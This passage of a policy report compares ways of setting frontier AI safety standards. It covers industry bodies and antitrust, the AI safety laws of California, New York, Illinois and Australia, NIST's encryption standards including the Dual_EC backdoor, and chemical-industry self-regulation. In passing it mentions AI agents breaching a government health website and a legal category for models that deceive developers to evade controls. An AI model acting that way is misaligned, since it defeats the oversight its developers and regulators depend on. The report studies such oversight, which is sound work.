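OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the three companies did not need an antitrust waiver for their safety discussions, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. But *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to pursue a coordinated slowdown. These positions are compatible if the labs think they can write tests together without an exemption but would need one to agree to slow down.

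Officials have been sceptical of an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that combining regulation with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from competition. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, argued that legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any lab with a concern. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some lawmakers and smaller companies also oppose the narrow waiver for safety work that Amodei has requested.

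Congress may allow something narrower still. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed letting AI companies share information about loss of control over their systems, about cyber and biological threats, and about Chinese attempts to extract their data. Asianet Newsable, citing Bloomberg, reports that the proposal has become part of the annual defence bill. The proposal would help SAFA collect incident reports but would not cover a joint slowdown.

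Losing the federal overseer also made the legal problem worse. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions were immune from antitrust suits because the SEC had direct authority over them. With the right law, a federal supervisor of AI standards might have given the labs similar protection. Without one, SAFA would probably have to give up the power to coordinate a slowdown, the strongest measure in Hassabis's plan.

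### Foreign governments and immature tests

Hassabis hoped the American body would be a starting point for shared international standards. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo would accept an American, industry-funded body as judge. Britain wants to use its G20 presidency to build a regulatory coalition of its own, according to The National.

Hassabis's proposal could also have applied to foreign labs, since any frontier model would eventually have had to pass the tests to enter the American market. SAFA cannot keep models out of that market. A Chinese developer could ignore it without penalty, and a European regulator could treat its certificates as evidence from an interested party.

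Even a trusted body would have trouble measuring safety. Models soon reach the top score on a benchmark, which then can't distinguish between them, and evaluators often fail to report how uncertain their results are. A certificate can also go out of date when the developer changes the model. Hassabis would replace old benchmarks, perhaps every quarter at first. That would keep the tests difficult but make it harder to compare a model that passed in January with one that passed in July.

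Nguyen and colleagues recommend certifying a lab's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single test result. They also recommend stating that early evaluations deserve only provisional confidence. This would be more honest than a pass mark that nobody can justify, but it could repeat the weakness of ISO 42001 audits unless the monitoring includes regular tests of what the model can do.

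### Keeping industry money out of the definitions

Nguyen and colleagues would divide the work among separate institutions from the start. Two of the group have relevant government experience, Nguyen as chief AI officer at the NSA and Tabassi as chief AI adviser at NIST.

| Function | Who would do it | Role of industry money |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications: defining "safe" and "tested" | Neutral authors, still to be chosen | None |
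| Infrastructure: building shared testing tools | An engineering body such as MLCommons | Pays for it |
| Evaluation: testing the models | Public-interest institutions such as RAND and the Center for Democracy & Technology | Multi-year commitments, tied to access |

A lab could therefore pay for the software that runs a test but have no financial influence over which result counts as safe. Several evaluators could use the same tools, so readers could compare their findings. The labs would sign a single agreement to provide funding for several years and access to their models, including unreleased models they use internally. A lab that disliked a result could not then quietly withdraw its funding or access.

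The design also addresses security risks that FINRA has never faced in examining brokers. A frontier evaluation might reveal how to build a weapon, and a body with early access to every lab's models would be a prime target for spies. The design calls for secrecy rules to be in place before the first classified finding. The public would see a rating, the lab would receive the confidential findings, and only officials with clearance would see the most dangerous details. A small group of intelligence staff could help the evaluators improve their tests, but the government would not write the tests.

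They would also reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, and protect funding for work in areas such as privacy. They would give evaluators stable careers and set conflict-of-interest rules to discourage them from using the job to get hired by a lab. These measures address much of the distrust abroad and some of Cohere's complaint, though changing a standard would require satisfying more people.

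Funding for the specifications is the weakest part of the plan, which excludes money from AI companies but doesn't name another source. Governments could pay, though the Trump administration has shown little interest. Charitable foundations could also pay, but they would have to avoid donors who made their fortunes from AI. Defining a safe result probably costs far less than testing for it, so the sum may be manageable.

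Even with independent funding, the people who write the specifications would depend on the labs to explain how the newest systems work, as the drafters of the EU's code did. The funding would make it easier for them to reject a lab's advice, but it would not oblige the lab to follow the specifications. The labs could also refuse to sign the agreement on funding and access.

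## Laws that make frontier developers answer to a standard

Unlike voluntary schemes, laws don't let labs opt out. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models since September 2025, and Australia announced plans for one in November 2026. The American laws let each developer write its own safety framework and then require it to follow that framework. Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit. Australia's government intends to set more of the requirements itself.

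| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Framework duty starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| What the framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" each subject | "In detail", how it "handles" each subject | How the developer "approaches" each subject |
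| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $3 million |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

### What California requires

California's first attempt, SB 1047, went much further. It would have created a state board to set auditing standards and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. A first offence could have cost a developer 10% of what it spent on computing power to train the model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, then asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice. The legislature based a narrower bill, SB 53, on some of their recommendations.

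California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that "describes how" the developer approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards and the security of model weights.

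The requirement to "describe" a framework leaves nearly all its substance to the developer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for lawmakers, explains that the bill prescribes no particular standards and that developers need only explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. Developers have much less room once the framework is written, because they must "comply" with it. Only the attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer that departs from its own framework.

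The first of the ten subjects is how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". A developer could probably satisfy this clause by writing that it had considered ISO 42001 and adopted none of it. Adopting a standard doesn't earn a presumption of compliance, although it can in Europe. But a developer that promises in its framework to follow a particular standard must do so. A standards committee's text can therefore become binding in California, but only on companies that choose it.

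For incident reporting, California's emergency services office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements are about as strict as the state's, or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal requirements instead, and failing to do so violates state law. Voluntary federal guidance could gain legal force this way. The incident practices that American agencies published in October 2026 would probably not qualify, because they set no deadline comparable to California's 15 days.

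### A weak threshold, followed exactly

Suppose a developer's framework requires extra safeguards against cyberattacks only when a model can shut down a national power grid without human help. Tests show that its new model can break into most company networks but can't shut down a grid. The developer publishes a summary of the results and releases the model with no extra safeguards.

This developer has complied with California's SB 53 because it described a threshold and kept to it. If a rival promised extra safeguards as soon as a model could break into a company network, then released an equally capable model without them, it could owe up to $1 million, even though the two models are equally dangerous. So SB 53 gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise less.

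Publishing the framework partly offsets this incentive. Customers and journalists can see that the first developer's threshold is weak. Someone harmed by its model could also cite the framework in a negligence case, because SB 53 leaves other legal duties in place. A developer also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so it could not describe the model as harmless to hide the test results.

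The penalty is a modest deterrent. For any company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is less than 0.2% of that revenue, while the EU can fine a company of that size up to 3%. The expected penalty is even smaller because the attorney general won't detect every violation.

Like the start of EU fines, SB 53 changed how a standard was enforced but not who wrote it. The labs wrote their frameworks voluntarily before 2026, and California then made compliance compulsory. Unlike signatories of the EU's code, however, the labs could change the text in response. OpenAI, for example, has a separate framework for the law, and better compliance with it would not prove that the law had made the company follow its older framework more closely.

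### What the public will see

Frameworks and the reports that accompany new models are public, apart from redactions. Large developers must send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential, and so are incident reports. From January 2027 the emergency services office must publish a yearly report of combined, anonymised details about incidents. Readers will get some idea of how many incidents the state has reviewed, but they won't be able to compare labs' records.

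Many incidents will not be reportable. To count as critical, an incident must generally involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. SB 53 sets the threshold for catastrophic harm at 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or $1 billion in property damage. An incident also counts if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would not have to be reported unless it met one of these conditions. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

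### How the bills became milder

Anthropic supported SB 53 in a letter that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces. The company wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other labs already followed. It preferred disclosure to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It also warned that without the law, competition could lead labs to cut back their safety programmes.

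Several industry groups opposed the bill, and others, including the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed it unless lawmakers amended it. The committee lists the concessions made to address opponents' concerns:

- Lawmakers dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030.
- They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
- They took away the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers.
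- They narrowed some kinds of critical incident to those that cause actual harm.
- They removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, so outside testers and auditors lost them too.

The opponents still wanted more, including 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty. They also complained that SB 53 put its heaviest duties on large companies and could miss a small developer with a dangerous model. This criticism is fair because a model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's revenue.

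Anthropic's warning about competition turned out to apply to Anthropic itself. Five months after Newsom signed SB 53, the company dropped its pledge to pause. Under SB 53, a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it needs no one's approval, and the law gives California no power to block the change.

New York's law also became milder. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators first passed in June 2025 required reasonable safety protocols and barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). Under that version, the developer with the power-grid threshold could have broken the law by releasing its model, even though it had followed its framework.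 A first violation could have cost up to $10 million and later ones up to $30 million.

Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes to New York's RAISE Act with the legislature before and after signing it in December 2025. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that text from California's law replaced much of the original.

The final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still goes beyond SB 53 in some respects. A new office in the state's financial regulator can write rules to implement the act, and it may "consider additional reporting or publication requirements". The office could make the developer explain its power-grid threshold at length, but the word "consider" gives it no clear power to impose a stricter one. Large developers must pay the office's costs in shares that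 the regulator sets, but they don't choose who examines them, which avoids one weakness of the labs' own plan for a standards authority.

### Illinois sends in an auditor

Illinois adopted the audit requirement that California had dropped. It became the first state to require such audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The developer and auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

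The auditor gets access to the unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the framework and transparency rules. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for carrying out the rules have enough authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it with a summary of the findings. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details, and it also sends the state a redacted copy.

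The audit would go well for the developer with the power-grid threshold. The auditor would confirm that the developer had run its tests, applied its threshold and published what the act requires. The auditor's instructions don't include judging whether the threshold is too high, so a clean report could even make a weak framework look respectable. The audit would be much more useful against a developer that had a strict framework but had quietly skipped the tests, because California relies on the attorney general to discover such a failure.

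SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but it doesn't specify who should write them for frontier AI. If SAFA or the Appia Foundation wrote them, companies that had written the frameworks would also have helped write the rules for checking them.

Da Costa's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* reports that OpenAI supported SB 315, that an industry trade group opposed it, and that the penalty is $3 million. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI favours spreading nearly identical state laws to form the basis of a de facto national standard, which the company calls "reverse federalism". This makes commercial sense because following one set of rules in three states costs less than following three different sets.

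A rival bill would instead have let developers gain protection from liability by agreeing to standards written outside Illinois. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), as introduced in February, protected developers from liability for critical harms that they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety requirements or by signing a suitable agreement with a federal agency. This protection would have given developers a strong incentive to follow outside standards, but it would have left some victims without compensation.

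Other states have considered outside checks. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, provided for the attorney general to designate private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405 provided for a public register of AI auditors. Virginia has ordered a study of whether independent verification organisations would work there, according to DLA Piper (2026).

### Australia's plan

On 10 November 2026, after OpenAI's agents breached a government health website, the Australian government announced that it would make protections mandatory for frontier AI companies operating in the country. A new regulator would enforce them with technical advice from Australia's AI Safety Institute, and could impose "significant penalties".

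Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties. Companies would have to maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, identify and manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, and report incidents rapidly. They would also have to publish safety frameworks and respond to updated standards as technology changes.

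"Manage" could be a much stronger requirement than "describe". An independent evaluator would probably discover that the example developer's model can break into company networks. The regulator could then rule that the developer had failed to manage a serious risk, even though it had followed its framework exactly. Whether the regulator could do this depends on how the legislation defines a serious risk and who decides when a company has managed it.

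The announcement did not include a draft law, a start date or a definition of a frontier company. The plan also requires companies to publish their own frameworks. If the regulator can check only whether companies follow those frameworks, the final law could still resemble California's. Labs will be able to argue for that during the consultation.

The six duties reflect early advice from a parliamentary committee, but the government left out the committee's recommendation to limit how regulators could use information that a company volunteers about an incident. Such limits might encourage labs to report problems early, though they would make some violations harder to punish. The government has separately agreed to explore similar protections after a review of the health website incident. That review also recommended considering compulsory reporting of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents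 involving agents, which would cover cases that the American state laws miss.

### What Congress could change

Federal legislation could turn the American state laws into a national system or override them. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so a weak federal law that displaced the state laws could remove a lab's legal duty to follow its own framework.

The bipartisan "Great American AI Act", still a discussion draft when DLA Piper described it in July 2026, would have the federal government license and oversee independent verification organisations. Large frontier developers would have to hire these organisations for audits. Licensing could keep out incompetent or compromised auditors, but it would help with the power-grid threshold only if the auditors could also judge whether a framework was good enough.

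ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law, separates these two jobs. Accredited private firms could eventually share the technical task of checking whether a developer follows its framework. Only the government would judge whether the framework is adequate, and it would set minimum standards and update them regularly. Developers would contribute their expertise, but ARI says that "input is different from authorship". Under this plan, the regulator could reject the power-grid threshold before the developer released its model.

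The developer would choose one private verifier for each kind of risk, and the government would eventually assign a second. Fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, so a verifier would have less reason to please the company it examined. ARI concedes that no healthy market for such verifiers exists yet, so government examiners would have to do all the work at first. They would need enough money and technical staff to keep up with the labs.

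ARI would let states keep stricter laws. Developers could satisfy a state requirement by following the federal rules only if those rules covered the same conduct and were at least as protective. Illinois would keep its audits unless federal checks matched them, but the labs would get less of the national uniformity that OpenAI wants.

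## Government encryption standards, closed and open

Comparing standards from one agency on one subject makes it easier to see whether authorship matters. NIST, called the National Bureau of Standards until 1988, has written encryption standards for the American government since the 1970s, and it drafted four of them in very different ways. Two spread around the world, products using another hardly sold, and NIST had to withdraw the fourth.

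### What an encryption standard fixes

Encryption scrambles data with an algorithm, which is a set of rules, and a key, a string of ones and zeros that determines how the algorithm scrambles the data. A standard fixes the algorithm and the length of the key, and users pick their own secret keys. Two banks that follow the same standard can read each other's messages. No one has to enforce the choice of algorithm, just as no one has to enforce MCP's format, because a machine that uses a different algorithm can't read the messages.

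An attacker without the key can try every possible key, which is called a brute-force attack. Each extra bit in the key doubles the work. A 56-bit key has 2^56 possible values, about 72 quadrillion, and an 80-bit key has almost 17 million times as many. The attacker can also look for a weakness in the algorithm that allows a faster attack.

Buyers can't see such a weakness, because badly scrambled data looks much like well-scrambled data. The designer may even have planted it. Cryptographers call a planted weakness a backdoor or trapdoor. Buyers therefore have to trust either the designer or outsiders who have tried and failed to break the algorithm.

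### The Data Encryption Standard

The Bureau wanted a single algorithm to protect the government's unclassified data. It asked for candidates in May 1973, but none met its criteria, according to *Data Encryption Standard*, NIST's own history of the standard. IBM, which had already sold a secure system for cash transactions, submitted an algorithm after a second call in August 1974. The Bureau asked the NSA to help evaluate it, and the two agencies judged it the best of those submitted.

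Some computer scientists outside government distrusted the choice. They thought the 56-bit key was too short, and they wanted to know how IBM had designed the S-boxes, tables that replace one group of bits with another and provide much of the algorithm's strength. IBM would not explain all of its design criteria. It said that the NSA had learned something sensitive while testing the algorithm and had asked IBM not to discuss it publicly.

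The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) describes two workshops that the Bureau held to deal with the complaints. At the first, in August 1976, officials said a brute-force attack with their existing machines would take 17,000 years. Most participants thought someone could build a special machine for $10 million to $12 million, but that it would need six months to ten years to try every key. One scientist predicted that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day. The second workshop, in September 1977, concluded that the algorithm was sound, although participants complained that they could not assess it fully without the design criteria.

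The Senate committee's staff then investigated whether the NSA had weakened the algorithm. They found that the NSA had persuaded IBM that a shorter key was enough and had indirectly helped with the S-boxes, but had not tampered with the design. eWeek's *We Owe Much to DES* gives a different account, in which the NSA changed the S-boxes and cut the key from 128 bits to 56. The Senate staff had interviewed people at the NSA and IBM and had read over 200 pages of documents, so their account is probably better. But the full study was classified, so critics who distrusted the secret design could not check the investigation either.

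The NSA's help with the S-boxes seems to have been honest. Around 1990, academic cryptographers published a powerful new kind of attack and found that the S-boxes resisted it unusually well. One of IBM's designers later confirmed that his team had known about the attack in the 1970s. But the critics were right that the key was too short. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in under three days.

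By then the Data Encryption Standard (DES) had been in use for two decades. The Bureau published it in 1977, and federal agencies needed a formal waiver to use something else. Banks didn't have to use it, but in 1981 DES also became an American national standard. NIST (2016) says this filled a critical need in financial services as electronic transactions became common. eWeek calls DES the most popular encryption algorithm for 25 years.

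Banks had good reasons to use DES despite the suspicion. They needed encryption to protect their money, and anyone could test the published algorithm even without knowing why it was designed that way. The NSA had also recommended it to the Federal Reserve for transferring funds, which would have been reckless if the agency knew of a serious weakness.

### The Clipper chip

By 1993 the government was worried that good, cheap encryption would make wiretaps useless. On 16 April the White House announced a chip called Clipper, which would encrypt telephone calls but let the police listen with a court order. The NSA had developed the technology, working with the FBI, the Justice Department and NIST. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) explains how it was meant to work:

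1. The manufacturer builds a different secret key into each chip.
2. The government splits a copy of that key in two and gives the parts to two agencies, one in the Commerce Department and one in the Treasury.
3. For each call, the chip uses a separate session key. It also transmits a "law enforcement access field" containing the chip's serial number and the session key in encrypted form.
4. Police with a court order read the serial number, obtain both parts of the chip's key, and use them to recover the session key and decrypt the call.

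The encryption algorithm, Skipjack, had an 80-bit key and was much harder to attack by brute force than DES, but the government kept it secret. NIST argued in its official notice, *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994), that publishing Skipjack would let companies build devices that used it without the access field. That argument was sound, but keeping the algorithm secret to protect the access police wanted also prevented buyers from having it tested. EFF (1993) told NIST that secret standards "do not deserve the public trust".

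NIST received comments from 22 government bodies, 22 industry organisations and 276 individuals. Nearly all the industry organisations and individuals opposed the standard. Fifteen industry organisations and 193 individuals objected to the secret algorithm. Seven federal bodies and many others complained that the government had not announced important details, such as who would hold the keys. One member of NIST's advisory board on computer security and privacy called the proposal "content-free".

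EFF had collected and forwarded 225 of the comments, so the total partly reflects its campaigning. Industry's opposition mattered more because these companies would have to make or buy the devices. Companies could comment on the text but had no power over it. NIST answered the main objections without accepting them, and the commerce secretary approved the standard in February 1994.

The government had let a few outside cryptographers with security clearances examine Skipjack. They found no shortcut for breaking it, though they had limited time and resources. Then Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in another part of the system, the access field, as doc.surf's *Clipper chip* recounts. A receiving chip checked this field with a 16-bit checksum, a short number meant to reveal tampering. Since 16 bits allow only 65,536 values, a user could try invented fields until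 one passed by chance. The user would still have strong encryption, but the police could not recover the session key.

This flaw defeated the government's purpose but left ordinary users' privacy intact. A public review of the whole design might have found it before the government approved the standard.

AT&T had sold 10,000 to 15,000 of its encrypting telephone devices by early 1996, according to the National Research Council. That figure covers four models, some without a Clipper chip. The FBI bought 9,000 devices to get the market started. If AT&T's figure includes all of these, the FBI bought 60% to 90% of the devices sold. Blaze writes in *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)* that the government was the only major customer and that most of its units sat unopened in storage for over ten years. NIST had estimated that the key storage system would cost $14 million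 to set up and $16 million a year to run.

Export controls made it very hard to sell strong encryption abroad, but companies could freely export products with Clipper, as Blaze explains in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*. This was a substantial incentive, but it did not help much if foreigners refused to buy a telephone whose keys the US government held. Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, interviewed about a dozen people involved in the dispute and conclude that industry's fear for its global growth did most to end the policy, though they acknowledge that their interviewees may have been protecting their reputations. The spread of free encryption software such as PGP also gave people who wanted privacy an alternative.

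### An open competition

In January 1997 NIST announced that it would develop the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), and this time it invited the world's cryptographers to compete. It accepted 15 candidates in 1998 and asked researchers to analyse them. Their analyses helped NIST choose five finalists: MARS, RC6, Rijndael, Serpent and Twofish (NIST 2001). After another round of public analysis, NIST chose Rijndael, designed by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen.

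A competition gives experts a reason to work hard on someone else's standard. Each team could improve its own chances by finding a flaw in a rival's design, and any researcher could make a name by breaking a finalist. By October 2000, when NIST explained its choice in a slide presentation, no one had found a successful attack on any of the five finalists. NIST considered all five secure enough and chose Rijndael for its combination of security, performance and flexibility.

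The NSA took part again, but more openly than in the 1970s. It tested how the finalists would perform in hardware, and the public could read its report to NIST in May 2000, before the decision.

The finished standard came out on 26 November 2001, almost 59 months after the first announcement. This open process took longer than the 41 months Europe's committees needed to get their first AI standard into legal effect. NIST concedes that competitions take a lot of time and money.

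AES spread far beyond the government's own computers. ISO included it in an international standard, it is the preferred algorithm for securing Wi-Fi, and software that implements version 1.2 of TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, must support it. NIST reports that its programme had validated more than 5,700 implementations by 2020. That figure covers only products whose makers sought validation, so it understates how widely people use AES, but it also shows an unusual amount of checked compliance. Laboratories can check compliance by feeding a product test data and seeing whether it produces the right output.

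### A random number generator from the NSA

Security software uses random numbers to make encryption keys, and an attacker who can predict the numbers can work out the keys, however strong the algorithm is. In 1998 X9, a committee that writes standards for the financial industry, began work on a standard for generating random numbers. NIST supplied the editor, and the NSA contributed a method called Dual_EC_DRBG. In 2006 NIST included that method in its own guidance as one of four approved generators.

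Dual_EC uses two published points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical object whose points can be added together. In simplified form, the generator derives a secret number *r* at each step. It releases most of *rQ* as output and uses *rP* to set its next internal state. Suppose the person who chose the points knows a number *d* for which P = *d*Q. After guessing the few bits that the generator withholds, that person can multiply the output by *d*:

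*d* × *rQ* = *r* × *dQ* = *rP*

This reveals the next state and therefore all later numbers. Nobody else can feasibly calculate *d* from P and Q, or tell whether the person who chose them kept it.

Cryptographers raised this possibility while X9 was still drafting. They also found a slight statistical bias in the output, and fixing it would have made a backdoor impractical to use. X9 and NIST instead added a way for users to generate their own points. But they still recommended the original points, and NIST required companies to include them to get its validation. Companies that wanted the safer option therefore had to do extra work for no additional approval.

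NIST explained these decisions to reviewers in 2014, and the minutes appear in the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014). NIST said that the Defense Department was already using the original version and that a backdoor had seemed unlikely. NIST's specialists had concentrated on the other generators, which were closer to their expertise. NIST admitted that it had asked whether it believed there was a backdoor, when it should have asked whether to standardise a generator that could have one.

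More than 50 validated products included Dual_EC, though many probably used another generator by default. The most important exception was BSAFE, a software library from the security company RSA, which used Dual_EC by default in some versions. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA to use the method, and RSA denied the report, according to Silicon UK's *NIST Stops Recommending Controversial Random Number Generator*.

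In September 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, suggested that the agency had deliberately sabotaged the Dual_EC algorithm. Benton's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* reports that the documents described the NSA as having become the "sole editor" of the guidance. NIST immediately advised people to stop using Dual_EC. It removed the algorithm from its draft guidance in April 2014 and from the final version in 2015.

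NIST (2014) attributes the removal to its own evaluation and to the public's lack of confidence. NIST did not announce that it had found a backdoor. NIST considered generating new points, which might have solved the technical problem, but by then few people would have trusted the result.

### What NIST changed

NIST's director asked an advisory committee to review how the agency wrote its encryption standards. The committee recruited seven experts, including Ron Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, and Vint Cerf of Google. In its July 2014 report, the committee recommended more openness, more cryptographers on NIST's staff, and competitions where appropriate. It also said that NIST could ask the NSA for advice but must be able to assess and reject it.

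NIST published its revised process in March 2016. In it, NIST promises to credit other agencies publicly for contributions that significantly affect a standard, to publish and answer comments on drafts, and to give reasons for every substantive change. It also promises to analyse any constants in the algorithms it considers, which would include points like P and Q. Before the review, NIST had often acknowledged the NSA's involvement in a standard, but not all of the NSA's feedback was on the public record.

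The law still requires NIST to consult the NSA, the two agencies' technical staff still meet monthly, and the names of some NSA employees are still secret. NIST also keeps the final decision on every standard. It planned to review the process document at least every five years, but as of May 2026 its publication record listed no edition after the first.

The 2014 review also looked at 15 elliptic curves that the NSA had generated for digital signatures. The NSA had generated the curves meant to be random by putting starting numbers through a published one-way function, and NIST could verify that the curves came from those numbers. NIST couldn't tell how many starting numbers the NSA had tried before choosing. Someone who knew of a secret weakness might have kept trying until a weak curve appeared, but researchers knew of no class of weak curves large enough to make that practical. Outsiders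 could still check more about these curves than about Dual_EC's points, which the NSA had also supplied.

### Openness, buyers and purchasing power

| | DES | Clipper | AES | Dual_EC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | IBM, with NSA advice | NSA | Two Belgian cryptographers | NSA |
| Reasons for the design | Partly secret | Known, but algorithm secret | Public | Choice of points unexplained |
| Testing by outsiders | Open to anyone | A few cleared experts | Open to anyone, with a competition | Open to anyone, but the secret *d* could not be ruled out |
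| Benefit to a private buyer | Protects its data | Protects its data, except from police access | Protects its data | Little that the other three generators lacked |
| Federal position | Required unless waived | Optional | Required | One of four approved methods |
| Result | Used for decades | Hardly sold | Used worldwide | Withdrawn |

DES counts against any simple rule that companies neglect standards written without them. Banks adopted it even though they had no control over the text and many experts suspected the government of weakening it. IBM helped write DES, so one could call it a joint standard between one company and the state, but it still counts against the rule because IBM's involvement did little to reassure everyone else.

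AES is also weaker evidence for joint drafting than it first appears. Outside cryptographers designed the candidates and tested them before the decision, but NIST alone chose the winner. The openness of the competition probably explains much of the trust in AES. It can't explain all of its adoption, since DES spread widely after a less open process.

Federal purchasing helped both standards by guaranteeing a market for products that implemented them. The government also bought Clipper devices, but it didn't require agencies to use them, and its purchases didn't lead private customers to pay for a feature that served the police. Government demand seems to help a standard most when other buyers want the product anyway. The encryption cases are therefore a limited guide to frontier AI, because a lab's safeguards protect many people who are not its customers.

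The committee's approval made Dual_EC more credible, but the other members had no control over its most important part, the elliptic curve points, which the NSA had chosen. Members could comment, and they identified the right problem. But NIST lacked the confidence or expertise to reject the NSA's points, and companies needed to use them for validation. Drafting is joint in practice only if the other participants can examine a contribution and refuse it.

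## Industry-written standards in chemicals and nuclear power

After disasters in their industries, American chemical companies and nuclear operators each wrote their own safety rules without a government co-author. Chemical companies that joined their industry's programme do not seem to have cut pollution faster than those that stayed out. Nuclear operators accepted tough inspections by their peers, and their plants became much more reliable. Industry wrote both sets of rules, so authorship cannot explain the difference.

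### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Industry polls found that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a company with a good record could do little on its own to protect its reputation. Jennifer Nash, who has studied trade associations' environmental codes, observes that associations impose them only in industries that the public considers untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

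The Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted the Responsible Care programme in October 1989 and required all its members, about 180 companies by the late 1990s, to take part. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes the programme's six codes, which contained over 100 management practices in areas such as process safety, pollution and emergency planning. The codes required companies to set up these practices but not to achieve particular results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

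Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association the results, signed by its chief executive. The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had not expelled anyone by the time of King and Lenox's study. One of its board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Part of the reason was antitrust law, which limits how far competitors can punish one another.

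A company could therefore join for its reputation and change very little. King and Lenox compare membership to a smoke screen that makes good and bad companies look alike. After an accident, a member could also argue that it had followed accepted practice.

In 1992, campaigners from the Public Interest Research Group tested one of the programme's easiest promises to keep, that members would make their safety and environmental policies public. They phoned 192 participating plants with nine questions. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58% responded, and only 17% of those, about 19 plants, answered every question.

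### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which American factories must report their emissions of hazardous chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, so it began before Responsible Care did. Of these companies, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990. Most were large, and members owned about a third of the plants.

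To account for some chemicals being more harmful than others, King and Lenox divided a plant's emissions of each chemical by the size of spill that triggers an emergency report, which is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. A plant that emits 10 pounds of arsenic and 5,000 pounds of the alcohol scores 10 + 1 = 11, and cutting one pound of arsenic lowers the score as much as eliminating all the alcohol. King and Lenox then compared each plant's score with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

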